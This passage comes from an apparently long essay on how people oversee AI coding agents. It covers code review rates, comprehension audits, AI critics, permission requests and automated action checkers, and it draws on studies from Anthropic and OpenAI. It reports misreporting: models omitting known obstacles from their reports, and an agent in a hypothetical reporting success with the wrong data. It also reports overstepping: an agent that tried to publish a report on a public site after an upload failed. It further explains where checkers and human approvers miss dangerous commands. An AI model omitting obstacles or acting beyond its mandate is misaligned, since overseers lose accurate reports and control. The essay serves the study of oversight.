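An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose two programmers each submit 10 AI-assisted changes, and colleagues review 9 of each person's. A third submits 80, of which colleagues review 56. Colleagues have then reviewed 74% of all the changes, but the average programmer had 83% reviewed, because that average weights each programmer equally. If programmers who don't use AI also have 83% of their changes reviewed, the rate for AI users is nine points lower when counting changes but the same when averaging across programmers.

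The lower review rate therefore seems to come from a few people who submit a great deal, rather than from a general tendency to merge AI-written code without review. The researchers had already put the most extreme cases, 42 accounts that used automation to merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, in a separate group. People reviewed fewer than 30% of this group's pull requests by the end, compared with about half in early 2024, and left comments on specific lines in 3% to 7%. These accounts were selected by volume alone, so not all of their code came from AI.

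### Comprehension audits

The same paper proposes that AI companies test whether their staff understand the code they have accepted. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, possibly including hundreds of pull requests, and call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the staff would explain how the code works, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, without asking an AI for answers. No one person would have to know everything, but somebody would have to understand each important part.

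If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team had filled the gap in its knowledge. Repeated failures would have wider consequences, such as the withdrawal of earlier releases. The company would not discipline individuals, so that they had less reason to hide what they did not know.

Auditors could discover a widespread problem without examining everything. If a quarter of all pieces of work would fail an audit, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. The researchers estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, plus time to introduce the auditors to the company.

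The proposal is untested, and it measures understanding rather than how many faults reviewers catch. A team could explain its design well and still miss a mistake in one line. But an audit could expose a team that approved code without reading it, even if the code happened to work.

The researchers also expect people to check code more carefully if they may have to explain it later, and cite Mosier and Skitka's work on accountability. Making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect, but a meeting that can stop a release is a stronger incentive than an experimenter's instruction.

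### AI critics

A second AI can help an overloaded reviewer by criticising the code the first AI wrote. In 2024 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, but reported fewer that did not exist.

Programmers have found the same division of labour useful in practice. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites a February 2026 talk by Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The project had fixed more than 100 problems that AI tools had found, but Stenberg said the tools still "need a human brain to filter, assess, fix". But a person who only filters an AI's findings will not discover what the AI missed, as in the experiment where developers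 started from GPT-4's draft reviews.

AI tools that review code have not obviously relieved the pressure on human reviewers. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 68% of developers said that AI had made their reviewing faster, and 11% said it had made it slower. But developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not.

AI assistance probably did not cause the extra difficulty, because developers with too much to review have the most reason to try it. One interviewee had built a reviewing agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. The comparison is also weak because 82% of developers had used AI for reviewing and only 1% had no experience of AI review. Still, people can finish each review sooner and fall further behind if the number of reviews grows faster than their reviewing speed.

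A reviewer is also less useful if it tends to miss the same problems as the author. HotHardware reports that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code and also automatically reviews every proposed change. The review can still catch careless mistakes, since a fresh reading may reveal something missed the first time. It is less likely to help when the code and the review are based on the same wrong idea of what the software is supposed to do.

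*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested whether AI reviewers could catch bugs that look reasonable to anyone who does not know the rules of the business. The researchers planted one such bug in each of five short programs. For example, an aircraft may need maintenance after a certain number of flying hours or a certain number of flights, whichever comes first, but the faulty program waited until the aircraft had reached both limits. Four AI models from three families reviewed the programs, and detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how obscure the rule was. Five bugs are too few for a reliable detection rate, but they show why a second review cannot replace knowing what the customer wanted.

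### Remedies

Newman and colleagues asked developers which changes in their organisation or way of working had helped most with the burden of reviewing. The last column of this table is a rough calculation from the other two columns that adjusts for how few people had tried some of the changes.

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Named it among the two most helpful | Share of those who knew it |
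|---|---|---|---|
| Authors check the change before submitting it | 41% | 27% | about 65% |
| Authors explain what they intended | 36% | 26% | about 70% |
| Limits on the size or complexity of a change | 18% | 11% | about 60% |
| Authors disclose how they made the change, including AI use | 18% | 10% | about 55% |

The survey collected opinions about which remedies helped, but it did not test whether any of them led reviewers to catch more faults.

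Smaller changes are easier to understand. Size was developers' most common complaint, and 47% said that changes were too large at least half the time. Agents can easily divide their work into small pieces, but reviewers still have just as much code to read in total, and each piece may look correct even if the pieces do not work together. A size limit will help most if it also leads authors to leave out code that nobody needs.

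An explanation of what the code is meant to do gives the reviewer something to compare it with. Several of Khojah's participants used the prompt in this way, and with a written rule, a reviewer would spot the aircraft maintenance bug at once. One manager interviewed by Newman and colleagues asks programmers to submit the code with a plan that gives the design and the reasons for it. The explanation is most useful if a person writes or checks it before the agent starts. An explanation that the agent writes afterwards will probably describe the code accurately but repeat any misunderstanding.

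Tests written by people are useful for the same reason. *Vibe Coding* concludes that AI-written tests are worse at detecting faults than tests written by people, even when the AI-written tests run without errors. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders above £50, and an agent takes this to include orders of exactly £50. If the agent also writes the test, the test will probably contain the same mistake and the code will pass.

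Weak tests could especially mislead reviewers of AI-written code. In an eye-tracking study by Bertram and colleagues, cited by Khojah and colleagues, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they believed a machine had written the change. People could write the tests for the most important rules and let the agent write the rest, since writing every test by hand would use up much of the time that agents save.

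Reviewers can also concentrate on the riskiest code. Fifty-seven percent of the developers said they had become more selective about what they looked at within a pull request, and 36% assessed the risk before deciding how much attention to give it.

Reading only the riskiest changes carefully can catch more faults than skimming every change, but only if reviewers judge the risk well. Suppose that 10 of 100 changes are faulty, and that a reviewer has time either to skim all 100, catching 20% of the faults, or to read 30 carefully, catching 60% of the faults in those 30. Skimming finds two faults. If the 30 changes the reviewer picks include seven of the faulty ones, careful reading finds about four. If the reviewer picks at random, the 30 will include three faulty changes on average, and careful reading will find fewer than two of them.

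A good choice of which changes to review would also make faults more than twice as common in the code that the reviewer reads, and people are better at finding things that are less rare. The Swedish breast screening trial used the same effect when it gave the highest-scoring exams to two radiologists. But a harmless-looking change can still cause a serious failure, so a team also needs to read a random sample of the supposedly safe changes to find out what it is missing.

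To counter habituation directly, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of the agents' code, and rechecking the work of anyone who has approved many changes in a row. With rotation, though, a newcomer may miss mistakes that someone familiar with the software would notice. A long run of approvals may just mean that the code was good, but rechecking would show whether it was.

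Many projects have made rules for authors instead. Rahman and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required authors to disclose AI use. Disclosure lets reviewers see which code may have had no careful human author, and Khojah's results suggest that they will spend longer on it, at least at first. Once authors disclose AI use for almost all code, disclosure will no longer help reviewers decide where to look.

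A few companies have instead removed human reviewers. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code **must not** be reviewed by humans." This avoids relying on tired reviewers, and it can be safe if the agents and automatic checks are good enough on their own. As with AI reviewers, a company could test this by having humans review only a random half of the changes.

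## People approving the actions of AI agents

A reviewer who finds a mistake in an agent's finished code can ask for a correction before anyone merges the code. But while it works, an agent may also delete files, send messages or change the settings of a live website, and a reviewer cannot always undo these actions later. Most products therefore let a person stop an action before or while it happens. The arrangement is still automation-primary, because the agent chooses and carries out each step.

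### Approving, interrupting and reading reports

The strictest method is for a person to approve every action. The agent shows the command it wants to run, then waits for the person to accept or reject it. Each decision takes only a few seconds, but the person has to work out what a line of code would do, often while doing something else. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, use it for an average of 20 hours a week. If an agent takes 300 actions in a four-hour day and asks about each one, it interrupts the person more than once a minute.

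Alternatively, the person can let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. As with supervising a car that steers itself, the person has to keep watching and notice trouble in time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of its turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Few people will watch an agent's output for that long.

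Supervising software is more forgiving than supervising a car, though, because people can undo most mistakes. Anthropic had Claude assess nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. For the other actions, a person can safely interrupt late if they notice the mistake.

Reading a report after the agent finishes takes the least attention. The person can do other work in the meantime and judge the result as a whole. But by then any harm has already happened, and the person may know only what the agent included in the report.

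### What people do with permission requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex, which may be true, but the approval rate alone does not show it. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer who rejected every harmful action and nothing else would approve 99.9% of requests. Most of the rejected 3% were probably harmless commands that people just didn't want.

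People are much more critical of plans than of single commands. When Claude proposes a plan and asks for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a plan gives people more to object to.

Many users have also arranged to receive fewer requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. Many of these rules are so broad that they allow almost anything. For example, a rule that permits every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any program it writes in Python, including one that deletes files. A quarter of sessions start with permission requests switched off altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own staff who used Codex,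 the company's coding agent, had written the same Python rule.

A safer way to avoid approval requests is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer where it can do little damage. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do.

People give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February 2026 data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

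Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, and it would mean that experienced users are still paying attention. However, interruptions would rise when people stop approving each step even if they watched no more closely, because they could no longer stop a bad step by rejecting it. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data cover only people who joined after mid-September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions was a very heavy user and may have worked differently from the start.

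In 32% of interruptions, people supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing damage was not among the five most common reasons. Experienced users' higher interruption rate therefore suggests that they follow the work, but not that they would spot a harmful command in time.

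An agent can also stop on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), and in 11% of cases it stopped to get confirmation before acting. Because the agent asks, people don't have to watch it constantly, but it asks only about decisions it treats as uncertain.

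### How many dangerous commands people catch

To find out how well people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed. Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate AI system that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

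In the formula from the first section, *b* was 0.86 for the testers and 0.11 for the checker. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this drop may be because testers who click through requests quickly see more of them, and so are overrepresented late in sessions. But even 17% is very low, so tiredness cannot be the main problem. The testers had a programming task to finish, every previous request had been harmless, and the dangerous one looked like the rest until they read it.

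The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would lose nothing if a command deleted something. A developer with a real customer database might read commands more carefully. Anthropic ran the study and sells the product that did well in it. A checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so false alarms matter too. They do not seem overwhelming in practice, since about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company that uses the checker, include at least one blocked action.

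In the published counts, the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the checker missed. They would have caught about 16 if the testers and the checker had missed commands independently, so the commands that the checker missed seem to have been harder for people too. Together, the checker and 1,053 human reviews would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone.

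Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the checker. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose which mode to use, perhaps for different kinds of work, and the comparison leaves out every session that the safety systems did not flag.

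### Handing routine approvals to a checker

Results like these have led developers to let a second AI system answer most of the requests. In Codex, the agent can read files, edit them in a permitted area and run ordinary commands inside a sandbox without asking anyone. If it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as connect to a website, it sends a request to a separate reviewer agent. The reviewer considers what the user asked for and what the action would probably do, then approves or denies it and gives a reason. After a denial, the main agent has to find a safer method or ask the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the guide to this feature, explains that it changes who reviews the requests without giving the agent more permissions.

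Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened to the action | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer agent and got approval | 713 |
| Denied, and the main agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and the main agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have received 720 requests instead of three. The reviewer approved about 99% of the requests it received, compared with the 97% that people approve in Claude Code. The two products send different actions for review, so the higher rate does not mean the reviewer is more lenient. This is another reason not to judge reviewers by how often they approve.

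Other coding tools have similar systems. Cursor reports that its checker blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations that use it. Anthropic made the checker the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend this to most of its Claude apps.

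Anthropic gives an example of the kind of mistake these systems are meant to stop. Claude was supposed to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The checker blocked this and asked the user what to do. Nobody had asked for anything dangerous, and a busy person might easily have approved the second upload, thinking it was another attempt at the first.

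Some decisions stay with the person. Claude Code's checker is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside party, so users who want to do this must run the command themselves or leave the automatic mode. If the checker blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

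### Six cases a day instead of 300

Suppose an AI agent takes 300 actions a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. A person who approves every action, at ten seconds each, would spend 50 minutes a day on approvals and see a harmful action about once every three days.

Now suppose a checker refers 2% of actions to the person and catches 80% of the harmful ones. The person gets six cases a day, about 4% of them harmful. If they still spend 50 minutes, they have more than eight minutes per case. Harmful actions are also 40 times as common among these cases as among all actions, which should help the person spot them, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. But harmful cases are still uncommon. The person will see one only about every four days, and 24 of every 25 referrals will be false alarms.

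The next table shows the results over 100 days, in which the agent takes 30,000 actions, 30 of them harmful. The first row uses the detection rate of Anthropic's testers.

| Arrangement | Cases the person sees | Share of those that are harmful | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves every action and catches 13.6% of harmful ones | 30,000 | 0.1% | 26 |
| Checker refers 2%, person rejects half of the harmful ones | 600 | 4% | 18 |
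| Checker refers 2%, person rejects all of the harmful ones | 600 | 4% | 6 |
| Checker blocks the same 2% without asking anyone | 0 | – | 6 |

The person would have to reject only about 17% of the harmful referrals to do as well as someone who approves everything at the testers' rate. A person with eight minutes for each case should be able to do that, although Anthropic's study did not test it.

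The last two rows have the same number of harmful actions because a person who sees only referrals cannot catch anything the checker missed. They can only confirm or overrule its warnings. Their role is to approve the 576 harmless actions that the checker would otherwise block, which is useful but different from backing up the checker. If harm matters much more than delay, it may be better for the checker to block an action and make the agent find another way, as Codex does first.

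Under this arrangement, no person looks at the other 98% of actions. In the example, six harmful actions pass the checker unseen in 100 days. The programmer Simon Willison made the same point about the 11% of dangerous commands that got past Anthropic's checker, though he agreed that constant confirmation is worse. Losing human review matters little if the person would have approved nearly all of those actions anyway, as Anthropic's testers did. It matters more if the person is careful, because someone who caught 90% of harmful actions would let through three in 100 days, half as many as the checker.

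The person also loses track of the work. A user who is asked to approve a command after 50 unseen actions has to catch up first, as Bainbridge's plant operators did at the start of a shift, or judge the command without knowing what led to it.

A single user also can't easily find out how often the checker misses harmful actions. About one in 4,900 of the actions it passes is harmful. A user who inspected ten passed actions at random every day would find a harmful one about every 16 months. A company with 1,000 such users could expect to find two a day, so random inspection makes sense only for large organisations and the developers. They could also plant harmless test cases, as Anthropic did with its testers.

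The example probably exaggerates how many cases real checkers refer to people. At the rate in OpenAI's illustration, an agent that took 300 actions a day would stop to ask its user about once every 11 days. Harmful actions must also be rarer in OpenAI's illustration than in the example, or the sandbox must make them harmless, because a checker that caught 80% of ten harmful actions in 10,000 would deny at least eight, and OpenAI's denies seven.

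Using one AI system to check another resembles Toyota's idea of Guardian checking Chauffeur. Both arrangements are weaker if the two systems share blind spots. OpenAI's reviewer is a separate agent that only reviews, so it does not have to balance caution against finishing the task. But it is also an OpenAI model, so it may misunderstand some situations in the same way as the agent it reviews.

### When the agent reports on its own work

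In most of the earlier cases, the person had information that didn't come from the automation. A driver sees the road, a pilot has an altimeter as well as an autopilot, and a radiologist looks at the same image as the AI. But someone who supervises an agent often learns what happened from the agent's own report. If the report leaves something out, the person may have no reason to look for it.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to update 200 prices from a supplier's new list. The agent can't find the list, so it uses last year's and reports that it has updated all 200 prices. The report is true, and even a careful reader would approve it. Like Skitka's students when their aid gave no prompt, the owner gets no warning of the problem, but the students had gauges that would have shown it to them.

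Some current models fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the company's two new models did this more often than their predecessor in two tests, though they did about as well on most tests of whether they behave as intended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary, which refers to "known obstacles", so the models had noticed the problems they left out.

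OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. This is an advantage over human inattention, which instructions often fail to reduce. But OpenAI could measure the omissions only because it knew what the obstacles were. If a report doesn't mention a missing file, the user cannot tell whether the file was there.

Better reports will help, but people also need information that does not depend on the agent's description. The shop owner could compare ten prices with the supplier's list, which would reveal the mistake in a minute or two. Products can automatically record which files an agent opened, which commands failed and what changed. These records are usually too long to read in full, so an automated checker could compare them with the report and point out anything the report omits. A person could then look up the relevant entry instead of trusting either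 system.

Permission requests avoid part of this problem, because the person sees the command itself. But understanding a command often depends on knowing why the agent needs it, and that explanation usually comes from the agent too.

### When the person does the work and the agent checks it

The roles can also be reversed, so that the person does the work and an agent looks for mistakes. OpenAI says that many of its engineers run an automatic review of their code before they share it, which is close to this arrangement, though agents may have written much of that code. There is far less published data on this arrangement than on permission requests.

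The check cost only about nine cents per fix in the test by Shen and colleagues. The larger burden is the person's time, because an agent can often do in minutes what takes a person hours. Anthropic reports that customers on its team and enterprise plans who use the automatic checker submit about 25% more pull requests than those who do not. These customers chose to use it and may have been more productive anyway, but the figure suggests that even waiting for approvals slows work down. Doing all the work by hand would take much longer.

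How much time a person saves by using an agent depends on the length of the task. Suppose a job takes a person four hours. Explaining it to an agent takes 15 minutes and checking the result takes 45, but the person has to redo a quarter of the jobs because the results are so poor. On average, the person spends two hours per job with the agent, half as long as without it. Now suppose a job takes 20 minutes, with five minutes to explain it and ten to check the result. If the person still has to redo a quarter of the jobs, the average with the agent is also 20 minutes, so the person saves no time.

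Short jobs are therefore good candidates for having the person do the work and an agent check it, especially when checking the agent's work would take the person almost as long as doing the job. So are jobs that consist mainly of a decision the person has to make anyway. A manager who must choose between two suppliers can write down the choice and the reasons, then ask an agent to check the figures for errors.

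The quality of the agent's work matters too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A draft below that standard can still be useful, but if a person has to redo most of it, delegating takes longer than doing the work with an agent as backup.

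A person can also take over single steps within a long job. If an agent spends a day reorganising a customer database, the person could write the one command that permanently deletes old records and have an agent count how many records it would remove. This adds a few minutes and puts the person in charge of the step where a mistake would be hardest to reverse, with automation as the backup. Claude Code users already do something similar when the checker does not approve a command and they have to run it themselves.

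Another compromise is for a person to write the plan, ask an agent to look for gaps, and then let the agent carry it out. The person does the part that takes judgement but little time, and the high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that people do think about them. Execution remains automation-primary, though, and still needs a checker. A sensible plan to upload a report to an internal drive might not cover what to do if the upload fails.
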